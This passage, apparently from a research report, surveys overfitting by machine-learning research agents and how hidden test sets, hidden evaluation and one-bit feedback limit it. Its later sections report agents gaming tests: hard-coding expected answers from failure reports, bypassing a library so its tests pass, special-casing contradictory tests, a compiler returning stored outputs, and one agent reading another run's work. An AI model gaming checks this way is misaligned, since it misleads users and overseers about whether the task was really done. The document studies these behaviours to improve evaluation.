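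Chan and colleagues also gave AIDE, running on the weaker GPT-4o, 100 hours and up to 5,000 scripts, and every hour they graded the script it currently ranked best. The medal rate was 8.7 percent with 24 hours and 11.8 percent with 100, but it sometimes fell along the way. They attribute these drops to AIDE's imperfect method of choosing its best script.

### The test sets and the human rankings

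Kaggle often keeps the test labels private after a competition ends. For those competitions, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually 10 percent of it, and checked that an example submission scored about the same on the original and new sets. Most of the new test rows therefore come from the same source as the agent's training rows, which limits distribution shift.

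An agent can still create a shift by splitting its data badly. In a competition on lung disease, the new test set contains only patients who are not in the training data. If an agent splits the training rows at random, the same patients can appear in both its training and validation parts, so even its first validation score may be too high.

Some of the new test sets are very small. The lung competition has about 18 test patients, compared with about 170 in the original. A competition on kidney tissue has three test images, and an agent's score on them determines its rank among people whom Kaggle scored on about ten other images.

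The agents also have newer methods than the original entrants, and their language models may have been trained on the winners' solutions. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate hardly changed, from 8.5 to 8.4 percent. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one model from 2024. The human rankings are a convenient common scale for comparing agents on the same test sets, but only a rough guide to how many people an agent would have beaten.

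*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) repaired four faulty MLE-bench competitions. In three of them, the files given to the agent contained the test answers or data that revealed them. The kidney competition, for example, included the annotators' outlines for the test images. The benchmark's maintainers had documented the faults but put off fixing them so that existing results would stay comparable. An agent that used such files could score well on the test without overfitting to its validation rows.

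### Choosing by the test score

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, tested an agent called AIRA-dojo on MLE-bench. They compared choosing the final candidate by validation score, as the agent usually does, with choosing it by test score. Choosing by test score gave a medal rate 9 to 13 percentage points higher, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Meta with many of the same researchers.

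No real selection method could be expected to recover all of those points. Suppose an agent has 100 equally good candidates with a true accuracy of 80 percent, and the test set has 1,000 rows. The agent's pick has an expected test score of 80 percent, whichever candidate it is. The oracle picks the candidate that was luckiest on the test rows. If the candidates' results on the same row correlate at 0.6, roughly the value implied by the ImageNet comparison described earlier, the oracle's pick will score about 82 percent on average. The two-point difference is due entirely to luck, but it can decide a medal on a crowded leaderboard.

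The rest of the oracle's advantage is a real loss, because the agent used the validation score to choose a candidate that is worse on new data. Sampling noise in the validation scores, adaptive overfitting, or a fault in the scoring code can cause this. The oracle figure combines the effects of all three with the oracle's own selection bias.

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) measured more directly how well agents' validation scores predict relative test performance, and found they were only 72.2 percent accurate. The paper attributes this to distribution shift and overfitting to the validation data, but noise alone could produce a similar figure. Suppose one candidate is truly one point better than another, both are about 80 percent accurate, and each is scored on its own 1,000 validation rows. The better one will score higher about 71 percent of the time.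 If both are scored on the same rows and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, this rises to about 81 percent.

### AIRA2's hidden evaluation

AIRA2, the agent the follow-up paper is named after, keeps a population of candidate programs and has eight workers, each with its own GPU. When a worker becomes free, AIRA2 picks a parent program, favouring those with high scores, and has the worker improve it or sometimes combine it with a second parent. Each worker is itself an agent that can run experiments and fix errors before it returns the result.

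Hambardzumyan and colleagues wanted to know whether the reported overfitting came from repeated use of the validation data or from unreliable scores. They designed a procedure called Hidden Consistent Evaluation, which divides the labelled data at random into three parts before the search begins:

- The training set, 80 percent of the data, is the only part whose labels the agents can see.
- The search set, 10 percent, supplies the score that guides the search. Agents see each candidate's score but not the labels.
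- The selection set, the remaining 10 percent, plays no role until the search is over. AIRA2 then submits the candidate that scores best on it.

AIRA2 uses the same split for every candidate and every run of a competition. It computes the scores outside the agents' working environment, so agents cannot report their own scores. The search set is what this report has called the visible set.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions, with three runs of up to 72 hours each. Their main measure is the percentile rank

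$$P=100\cdot\frac{N-R}{N-1},$$

where $R$ is the agent's place among $N$ leaderboard entries, so first place gives 100 and last place gives 0. For comparison, they ran a version without the protocol, in which agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores.

| Mean percentile rank | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
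| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives the advantage as 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, which doesn't match its table. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. Thirty competitions with three runs each would give 90 runs, but the medal rates reported for the version without the protocol are all consistent with a total of 101.

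The advantage is large either way, and AIRA2 kept improving when it used the protocol. Between 24 and 72 hours, its average rank rose in 24 competitions and fell in two, according to the paper's per-competition figures. In the other four, it was already at 100.

The evidence that performance gets worse without the protocol is weaker. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an early peak followed by a decline, but "stalled" describes their figures better. The drop from 56.8 to 56.3 is far smaller than the standard errors of more than four points, and the medal rate rose slightly over the same period, from 46.5 to 47.5 percent.

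### The case for noise

Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that what earlier work called overfitting was mostly evaluation noise. If every candidate has its own validation split, the highest score may belong to the candidate with the easiest split. An agent may also compute a score wrongly or misread it from a program's output.

They give an example from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, or whether they called it a tie. An agent's script stored the correct outcomes as text, such as "winner_model_a", but had the scoring function look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned a log-loss of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. No later candidate could beat it, so a search that ranked candidates by this score would keep an unremarkable model as its best to the end.

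A longer search is more likely to include a script with such a bug. If one script in 200 has one, the chance that at least one script has it is 39 percent in a search of 100 scripts and 92 percent in a search of 500. More validation rows would not help, because the score doesn't depend on the predictions. The result can look like overfitting, with a perfect validation score and a poor test score, though the model has not adapted to any instance.

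The main evidence against overfitting comes from the two held-back sets. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the final candidate either by its search-set score or by its selection-set score, and compared the test results. Both methods involve selection bias, since each takes the top scorer from the same list, but only the search-set scores had guided the search. If the agents had adapted strongly to the search set, choosing by selection-set score should have given clearly better test results. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept rising even when the final candidate was chosen by search-set score.

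Another comparison in the paper supports the same conclusion. A version of AIRA2 whose workers started from scratch every time, without parent programs, reached a percentile rank of 65.2 after 72 hours, compared with 76.0 for the full system. Building on earlier high scorers gave the full system more opportunity to adapt to the search set, but any overfitting that resulted hurt its rank less than the feedback helped.

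### What the comparison leaves open

Unlike in the full system, agents in the version without the protocol choose their own splits, can read the validation labels and compute their own scores, and the same scores guide both the search and the final choice. The near-tie between the search and selection sets suggests that a separate selection set contributed little of the 15 to 20 points. It doesn't show how much came from a common split, hidden labels or external scoring.

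Hiding the validation labels also prevents real overfitting. An agent that can read those labels can tune a model's settings to those rows hundreds of times within one script and report only the best result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed that opportunity at the same time as the noisy splits and the scoring bugs. Their result shows that agents adapted little, or harmlessly, to hidden labels, but agents in earlier experiments may still have overfitted to labels they could see.

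The timing does support their explanation. Overfitting through repeated feedback should start small and grow as the search goes on, but the protocol's advantage was already 16.5 points after three hours and about the same after 24, so most of it must come from something other than a long search. Lucky splits may not be the main cause either. Many agents use five-fold cross-validation, which scores every training row once and can therefore be less noisy than a single search set with a tenth of the rows.

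The near-tie also doesn't rule out overfitting during the search. If the search had followed chance features of the search set, every late candidate might have inherited them, and choosing by selection-set score could only have found the best of a weaker group. A more direct measure of adaptation would be a candidate's search-set score minus its selection-set score, averaged over all candidates produced at each stage, as in the hyperparameter experiments described earlier.

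AIRA2 also made fairly few queries. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent with one GPU can evaluate about 1 to 20 candidates a day on competitions that need heavy computation, and that eight GPUs can evaluate about eight times as many. That makes about 24 to 480 candidates in 72 hours. FunSearch, by contrast, tried at least 30,000 programs on AHC039. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more compute.

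### A test with other agents

Brilliantov and colleagues, from the Swiss university EPFL and Apple, measured how far an agent's own choice falls short of the oracle's, in percentile ranks, under different search methods. Each method used the language model GLM 5.2 and had 24 hours for each of 29 MLE-bench tasks. No agent saw a test score.

| Search method | Agent's choice | Oracle's choice | Shortfall |
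|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Mix of promising and little-explored candidates | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Always improve the best candidate | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Always improve the latest candidate | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

Independent attempts had the largest shortfall. No attempt could learn from another's score, so feedback between candidates cannot explain that shortfall. The shortfall was smallest in the continuous session, where one agent could build on all its earlier work.

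Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the scores of independent attempts are hard to compare because each has its own validation split, whereas a single session can reuse the same split. Independent attempts are probably also more varied, which gives the oracle more lucky test results to choose from.

Brilliantov and colleagues also tried a fixed validation split with hidden labels, similar to the one in AIRA2. With 12 hours of independent attempts, the split reduced the shortfall from 5.4 to 4.5 points, but the rank of the agent's own choice also fell, from 62.6 to 61.6. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and the researchers say the experiment was too small for firm conclusions. The results show no sign of a benefit as large as AIRA2's 15 to 20 points.

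Both results can be right. When attempts are independent, a misleading score can spoil only the final choice. AIRA2 also uses scores to pick the parents of new candidates, so one false high score can misdirect hours of work. GLM 5.2 may also have made fewer scoring errors than Gemini 3.0 Pro, which AIRA2's comparison used, though neither paper tests that.

When all attempts shared a starting program and validation method, the shortfall fell to 2.0 points, the lowest in this experiment. But the agent's choice ranked slightly lower than before, at 61.2, and the oracle's choice fell from 68.0 to 63.3. The shortfall shrank because the best available candidate was worse, so a small shortfall alone doesn't show that an agent is good.

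None of these experiments includes a fixed entry for comparison, whose gap between development and hidden scores could not come from the agent's tuning. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, uses existing reference designs for this comparison. On a task about multistorey concrete buildings, this gap was 0.107 larger on the benchmark's reward scale for six models' designs than for the best-known designs (95 percent confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of the excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set, and the other half could be overfitting.

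On another task in the same benchmark, an agent had to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of Python. It wrote shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the core interpreter, and measured speed only on those programs. Unlike the agents in AIRA2, which saw a single score for each candidate, it could tailor its code to specific practice cases.

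## How the kind of feedback changes what an agent can exploit

How closely an agent can fit the visible instances depends on what the scorer reveals about them. Suppose the scorer holds 100 visible questions with four possible answers each, so the correct answers contain 200 bits of information. The table lists five kinds of feedback on a submission, from least to most revealing.

| Feedback on one submission | Most it can reveal | What an agent can fit with it |
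|---|---|---|
| Whether it beat the best so far | 1 bit | The choice between whole versions |
| Total score | 6.7 bits | Fine settings and, with deliberate probing, single answers |
| Right or wrong on each question | 100 bits | The best answer to each question, combined from several submissions |
| Failures with the expected answers | All 200 bits | A lookup table after one submission |
| The questions and answers themselves | All 200 bits, plus the questions' content | A model trained on them |

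If the agent is told whether each of its answers is right or wrong, it can work out every correct answer in three submissions by answering A to every question, then B, then C. If it is told only its total score, it would need at least 30 submissions.

A program can use a stored answer only if it can tell which instance it has been given. On Kaggle the row number identifies the instance, but a program in a heuristic contest has to recognise the input. Although these contests have no answer key, an agent that could read the 100 live inputs could spend hours searching for a good answer to each one and store the results in its program. AtCoder prevents this by not publishing the inputs.

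### One bit instead of a score

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) compared one-bit feedback with full scores. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus edited a training script to improve a model on each of eight datasets, ranging from census records to images and text. In one condition, an agent saw each model's score on the validation data, the visible set. In the other, it learned only whether the model had beaten the previous best. The agents could not read the validation data in either condition.

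On hidden data from all eight datasets, the agents given one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat the agents given full scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents mostly choose between clearly different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

The one-bit scheme is a variant of the Ladder that never shows a number. It stops after 50 queries or seven improvements, and the first submission always counts as an improvement. By the seventh improvement, an agent can therefore have seen at most $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, different histories. The finite-history argument then gives a margin of error for the visible score after the $j$-th improvement,

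$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},\qquad N_j=\binom{49}{j-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of validation rows and $\delta_j$ is 0.05 divided by seven. All seven margins hold together with 95 percent confidence. With 5,000 rows, the margin grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh, far below the 21 points for 50 exact scores.

For accuracy the margins can be tighter, because right-or-wrong results vary less when accuracy is far from 50 percent. With this refinement, the final models had these margins:

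| Dataset | Validation rows | Final accuracy | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 |
| Synthetic gene expression | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 |

Across all improvements, the margins ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points, and validation and hidden scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. When an early and a late margin don't overlap, the agent has made real progress.

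The agents that were shown full scores did not noticeably overfit either. One-bit feedback was only a small disadvantage for these agents and provided a useful guarantee, but there was hardly any overfitting for it to prevent.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports much more overfitting with ordinary scores on heuristic-contest problems. It includes earlier experiments in which agents revised programs for ten ALE-Bench problems up to 100 times, guided by scores on a limited set of instances. The visible score improved while the score on the full hidden set did not 33 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, 43 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 56 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex.

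Ordinary overfitting probably doesn't explain all of this. The average gap between visible and hidden improvements was about 0.8 to 2.2 times the starting program's performance, with very wide uncertainty. By comparison, selection bias among 100 programs and FunSearch's gap on AHC039 were both only a few percent. Some programs may have crashed or exceeded the time limit on hidden inputs, but Zhao and colleagues don't break down the causes.

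### Strategies that fit in 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues also tested how much an agent's final strategy depended on the validation data. Each time an agent that received full scores improved on its best result, a second agent read the record of its work and summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent, with no memory of the search, then tried to rebuild the model from only this summary and the training data. The attempt counted as a success if the original model's validation result was no more than 5 percent better in relative terms.

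The fresh agents succeeded in 38 of 41 cases, failing twice on ImageNet and once on CIFAR-10. Summaries of 64 tokens gave the same count. In a separate test with a language model that had about 30 non-default settings, performance held up with 16-token summaries but dropped sharply with eight-token summaries, which no longer included details such as the batch size.

A short summary has little room for facts about particular instances. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary can carry at most about 530 bits, while the labels of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images contain about 16,600. A strategy that won by fitting hundreds of those images separately would lose most of its advantage if it had to be described in 32 tokens, but an instruction such as "use this network with this learning rate" would still fit.

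The summaries that Bertran and colleagues print are recipes of this kind. A 64-token summary for the film reviews lists a standard language model, a learning rate, a batch size and a few other training settings, and does not mention any review.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these examples suggest. With 5,000 rows and the same vocabulary, counting every possible 32-token summary gives a margin of almost 20 points. The guarantee also applies only to the rebuilt model, so it doesn't rule out overfitting in the original.

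The 5 percent criterion is also lenient on some datasets. On the film reviews, agents that received an empty summary averaged 91.1 percent, and the final model in the one-bit experiment scored 94.3 percent. The relative difference is 3.5 percent, so an agent with an empty summary would probably have passed. The same holds for the census data, and these two datasets account for eight of the 38 successes. On the gene data, agents with an empty summary reached only 61.8 percent, compared with 74.9 percent for the final one-bit model, so a success there means much more.

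### When agents can read the validation data

To check that rebuilding would fail for an overfitted model, Bertran and colleagues provoked overfitting. They let the agents read the validation rows and told them their sole objective was to maximise the validation score. At 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10 percent better, in relative terms, than the hidden one. The agents had trained their models on the validation rows, sometimes mixing them into the training data and sometimes training on them alone in a second phase.

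Fresh agents then tried to rebuild the models from summaries of 128 tokens. The rebuilt models fell more than 5 percent short in all 38 overfitted cases and in 6 of the other 64. As a test for overfitting, the method therefore caught every overfitted model and wrongly flagged 9 percent of the rest.

These cases were easy to catch. If a model does more than 10 percent better on validation rows than on hidden ones, a fresh agent that rebuilds the legitimate part of the strategy will almost certainly fall more than 5 percent short. The experiment provides little evidence on whether the method would detect a gap of one or two points, which is often enough to decide a contest.

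The researchers replaced the neutral instructions with aggressive ones, made the data readable, and used smaller validation sets for five of the eight datasets, all at the same time. They cut CIFAR-10's validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and added some wrong labels, and they cut ImageNet's from 25,000 to 500. No condition combined readable data with the neutral instructions, or the aggressive instructions with scores alone. Access to the data was necessary for this exploit because an agent can't train on rows it can't read, but it is unknown whether the agents would have done the same without being told to maximise the score.

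Letting agents see some test data need not spoil a ranking based on other data. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose training data for language models in five subjects. After each round, the agents received the model's scores and individual answers on one set of benchmark questions. The reported results came from other questions, which the agents never saw. On those, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, improved the models by 2.3 points on average, and OpenAI's Codex improved them by 0.6.

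### Knowledge memorised in training

A summary may be short only because the agent reading it already knows a lot. Bertran and colleagues build on a proposal by Arora and Zhang, who measure a strategy by the length of the description an expert would need. The expert may know the field, but nothing that researchers learned by reusing the test set. A language model trained on recent papers doesn't meet that condition for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because many of those papers describe methods chosen partly for their scores on these datasets.

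If the model has memorised some of the validation answers, the guarantee fails however short the summary is, because a few words could be enough to make the agent recall something it learned from the test set. The gap between validation and hidden scores might not reveal this. Bertran and colleagues made both sets by randomly splitting the standard test data, so knowledge of the old test images would raise both scores about equally. Recht and colleagues collected new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and their results suggest that years of reuse had caused little overfitting, but they tested models built by people rather than agents.

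Bertran and colleagues answer that their agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and that very short summaries worked less well. Agents given an empty summary did only about as well as the original agents did on their first attempt. These results show that the summaries contained useful information, but that information could still have pointed the agents to something they had memorised. The empty-summary test also left out CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where memorisation is most likely.

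The synthetic gene data provides better evidence because a language model is unlikely to have seen its labels in training. Fresh agents rebuilt all four models from 32 tokens. Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on datasets collected after the model's training ended.

### A result for each test

In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), agents had to recreate an interactive data table in another web framework, as a library that other programmers could reuse. A library does nothing by itself, so the 222 tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use it. Agents with access to the tests could see each test's name and whether it had passed, but not how it worked.

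Six runs without access to the tests scored between 148 and 189. Of the 12 runs with access, the 11 that used the tests all scored 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, the agent had written some of the table's functions directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was unused or missing. In one such run, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's column-resizing code, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change to a properly connected library made 12 of the 29 fail.

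| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are an aid, not the goal | 0 of 3 runs | 2 of 3 runs |
| No such warning | 2 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |

The table shows the number of runs in which at least one function bypassed the library. The second set of instructions also left out some other guidance. One GPT-5.5 run in the first row never used the tests.

This is not overfitting to instances, because the demonstration page behaved correctly and would probably pass new tests of the same kind. A hidden set would have to test the library separately to detect the problem.

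### Failure reports with the expected answers

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa et al., 2026) describes an accidental leak of test answers. The task came from an app for people memorising the Quran. A program had to work out which verses appeared in a noisy speech transcript and divide the transcript by verse. Its score was the sum of its error rates for finding the verses, dividing the text and rejecting recordings that contained no recitation. An empty program scored 2.0.

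Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each made three runs, limited to 30 experiments or one hour. In the first study, the agents improved their programs on the same 258 recordings that determined the result. When a program missed a verse, the failure report printed the expected verse number.

Codex reached errors of 0.005 to 0.010, and Claude Code reached 0.062 to 0.088. But the final Codex programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while the Claude Code programs contained none. One Codex program recognised a particular garbled transcript and returned its verse. The instructions did not forbid hard-coding. After 13 experiments, about when Claude Code stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead, with errors of 0.026 to 0.044.

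For the second study, the researchers divided the recordings into 151 for training and 107 held out. They fixed three hypotheses in advance:

- Codex would have a much larger gap between training and held-out error than Claude Code.
- The difference between the agents would shrink or reverse on held-out recordings.
- Both agents would still do far better than an empty program.

| Run | Training error | Held-out error | Held-out error without the rejection part |
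|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

Askarbekuly and colleagues count the first hypothesis as confirmed because the average gap was 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code. Most of that difference comes from one recording. The held-out set had only two recordings without recitation, and the second Codex run misjudged one of them, which added 0.5 to its error. Without the rejection part, the average gaps are 0.065 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code, which are too close to tell the agents apart with three runs each.

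They consider the second hypothesis half confirmed. Codex's large lead disappeared in the total held-out error, but when the rejection part was excluded, Codex still had a lower average error than Claude Code, 0.085 against 0.121. Every run confirmed the third hypothesis.

None of the Codex programs in the second study contained a hard-coded verse number. The researchers had made four changes at once: they held out recordings, removed the expected answers from the failure report, told the agents about the split and isolated the runs from one another. The study therefore can't show which change mattered most. They isolated the runs after Codex read another agent's unfinished solution through shared version-control files, in a run they later discarded.

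The held-out recordings may have been slightly easier than the training recordings. In three extra runs with the coding tool Cursor, which tuned its programs less, held-out error was lower than training error every time (for example, 0.305 against 0.388). If the held-out recordings were easier, the other agents overfitted more than the gaps in the table suggest.

### How often agents hard-code visible tests

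*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured hard-coding on 154 difficult programming problems. Agents could read and edit most of the tests, and each failure report showed the input and the expected output. The researchers held out up to ten tests per problem without telling the agents. They also used language models to look for hard-coding, and people reviewed the suspicious cases.

| Agent | Hard-coding on 145 clear problems | Hard-coding on 9 ambiguous problems |
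|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% |

In the ambiguous problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, so an honest solution could fail. The percentages for these problems come from only four, three and two cases. On clear problems, hard-coding was rare even though the expected answers were visible. Claude Code more often wrote a shortcut that worked for many inputs but not all, doing so on 20.7 percent of the clear problems.

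Held-out tests were an imperfect way to detect shortcuts. Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven contained hard-coding or similar cheating, three used partial shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three other shortcuts by Claude Code passed every visible and held-out test.

These rates are for models from 2025. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Gabor and colleagues found that more capable Anthropic reasoning models cheated less on the same problems. They caution that these models may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

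Instructions can greatly change how often an agent exploits tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, so an agent could pass only by violating the specification, for example by recognising the test and returning the expected answer. On one set of short problems altered this way, GPT-5 passed 92 percent of the time under loose instructions, but 1 percent when instructed to stop and report faulty tests. The same change reduced the pass rate of OpenAI's o3 from more than 85 percent to 33 percent.

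The strict wording helped much less on larger software projects. GPT-5 passed 54 percent of the impossible tasks, down from 66 percent under looser instructions, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent, down from 55. Letting agents end the task by flagging a problem reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 54 to 9 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Zhong and colleagues also varied access to the tests. Hiding them brought the rate close to zero but made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, they solved the original tasks about as well as before, but could still write special cases for particular tests. Repeated feedback from several submissions had a smaller effect, raising the average rate from 33 to 38 percent.

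A search that keeps the highest-scoring program can favour hard-coding even if agents rarely attempt it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues asked Codex to write a compiler. One version was a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. A later version recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs from a 2,900-line table. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search chose it over the genuine compiler.

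Such deliberate exploits were rare across the benchmark's 30 tasks. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed in combination. The visible tests check features one at a time, while the held-out tests combine them, so the gap between the two scores partly reflects this difference in what they test. Another compiler, written by Claude Opus 4.6 under human supervision and never tuned on *SpecBench*, scored 97.8 percent on the visible tests and 83.3 percent on the held-out ones. It lost most of the 14.5 points because it accepted invalid programs, which the visible tests never included.

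## How hidden test sets are designed and what they limit

Withholding part of the test set makes overfitting to the visible part less useful for winning, though entrants can still do it. How much less useful depends on several choices by the organisers, each of which affects a different part of the gap between scores on the visible and hidden parts.

| Design choice | What it reduces | What it leaves |
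|---|---|---|
| Hidden instances separate from the visible ones | Selection bias and adaptive overfitting in the final score | Sampling noise, distribution shift, poor choices of what to submit |
| More hidden instances | Sampling noise in the final score | Inflated provisional scores |
| Fresh inputs from one generator | Distribution shift between the two sets | Programs that suit only that generator |
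| Ranking one or two submissions per entrant | Selection bias on the hidden set | The risk of submitting the wrong program |
| Waiting times and submission caps | Adaptive overfitting and, slightly, selection bias | Search on the entrant's own machine |
| A third set used only for selection | The choice of candidates that merely suit the visible set | Noise in the third set, and less data for training |

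### Keeping the two sets apart

If the final score includes some visible instances, an entrant keeps part of any gain from overfitting. Suppose tuning has raised a program's score on 100 visible inputs to 2 percent above its long-run average. If those inputs are among 2,000 used for the final ranking, the final score is 0.1 percent too high on average. If they are among only 200, it is 1 percent too high. AtCoder excludes the provisional inputs from the system tests of its long contests, so none of this gain carries over.

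If an entrant discards a better program because it scored poorly by chance on the visible inputs, a separate hidden set can't undo that choice. The submitted program's score on the hidden set is unbiased, but on average it is lower than the discarded program's would have been.

### How many hidden instances a ranking needs

Suppose two programs run on the same inputs, and the difference between their scores varies from input to input with standard deviation $s$. After $n$ inputs, the observed average difference will be within $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$ of the true one about 95 percent of the time. Bringing this margin down to a difference of $\delta$ takes

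$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

inputs. If $s$ is 5 percent of the mean score and $\delta$ is 0.2 percent, $n$ is about 2,400. With 50 inputs, the margin is 1.4 percent, so a lead of 0.2 percent is very weak evidence that one program is better.

| Hidden inputs | 95% margin | Chance that a program truly 0.2% better scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4% | 61% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 66% |
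| 300 | 0.6% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 2,400 | 0.2% | 97.5% |

AtCoder computes live scores from 50 to 300 inputs, and in short contests those inputs also decide the ranking. With the 100 inputs of AHC006, the margin would be about 1 percent if scores varied as assumed here. According to Imajuku and colleagues, the system tests of long contests use thousands of inputs. That is enough to detect differences of 0.1 to 0.3 percent. AtCoder's rules for AHC001, the first long contest, refer entrants to the problem statement for the exact number of inputs in each test, so entrants can estimate in advance how far luck might move them in the ranking.

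Even 2,400 inputs may not be enough to establish a difference of 0.2 percent. If the true difference is exactly 0.2 percent, the observed difference will exceed the margin only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 4,900 inputs. No practical number of inputs will rank every entrant correctly. If 100 entrants were spread evenly over a range of 2 percent, neighbours would differ by about 0.02 percent, and separating them would take about 240,000 inputs.

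Running every program on the same inputs greatly reduces the number of inputs needed. If each program's own score varies by 10 percent from input to input, testing the two programs on different inputs would require about 19,000 inputs each instead of 2,400.

Right-or-wrong scores are noisier. If two classifiers differ on 5 percent of rows, with one right and the other wrong on each, detecting a difference of 0.2 percentage points in their accuracy takes about 48,000 rows. That is nearly five times the minimum that Roelofs and colleagues suggested for keeping overfitting small on Kaggle.

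A generator can easily create thousands of hidden inputs, but the organiser still has to run the entrants' programs on them. At two seconds per input, 2,400 inputs take 80 minutes of processor time per program. For 1,000 entrants, that is 56 days on one processor core or 13 hours on 100 cores. An organiser can do this once per entrant but would struggle to do it for every submission.

### Fresh inputs and secret seeds

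An instance generator always produces the same input from the same seed. In AHC055, AtCoder let entrants download the inputs for any range of consecutive seeds. When the organiser uses the same generator for the provisional and system tests, only the list of seeds is secret.

That list has to be unpredictable. If an organiser used seeds 0 to 1,999, an entrant could generate the entire hidden set during the contest and store good answers in the program.

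Entrants have to trust the organiser not to change the seeds after seeing the submissions, unless the organiser uses a *hash commitment*. Before the contest, the organiser writes the seeds to a file and publishes the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. After the contest, the organiser publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the hash, regenerate the inputs and rerun a program. A matching hash shows that the organiser fixed the seeds before the first submission, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a standard function such as SHA-256.

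The match doesn't show that the organiser chose the seeds at random. An organiser could try many lists beforehand and commit to one that suits a favoured method. Someone could also leak the file during the contest. The organiser can fix both problems by deriving the final seeds from the committed file together with a public random number drawn after the contest closes, such as a lottery result.

A hash can also reveal a secret that is too short. If the file contained only one 32-bit number from which the organiser derived all the seeds, there would be about 4.3 billion possible files. A computer that checks a billion hashes per second could try them all in about four seconds, and an agent could easily write that program. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents this.

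The rules pages of AtCoder's AHC063 and AHC066 don't include a hash of the final inputs. One would naturally go in the problem statement, alongside the number of inputs. Publishing it would assure entrants that the organiser hadn't picked the final inputs to favour someone's program, but it wouldn't narrow the gap between provisional and final scores.

### Which submissions count

If the organiser scored every submission on the hidden set and counted each entrant's best, selection bias would return. Suppose an entrant makes 100 equally good submissions, with the same variability (10 percent) and correlation (0.9) as in the earlier examples. The best would score about 0.18 percent too high on 2,000 hidden inputs, which is almost as much as the difference that 2,400 inputs can detect, and 0.8 percent too high on 100 hidden inputs.

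Kaggle's limit of two chosen submissions removes most of this bias. Under the same assumptions, the better of two would score 0.04 percent too high on 2,000 inputs. The bias is larger if the two submissions are very different, which gives entrants one reason to choose a cautious model and a risky one.

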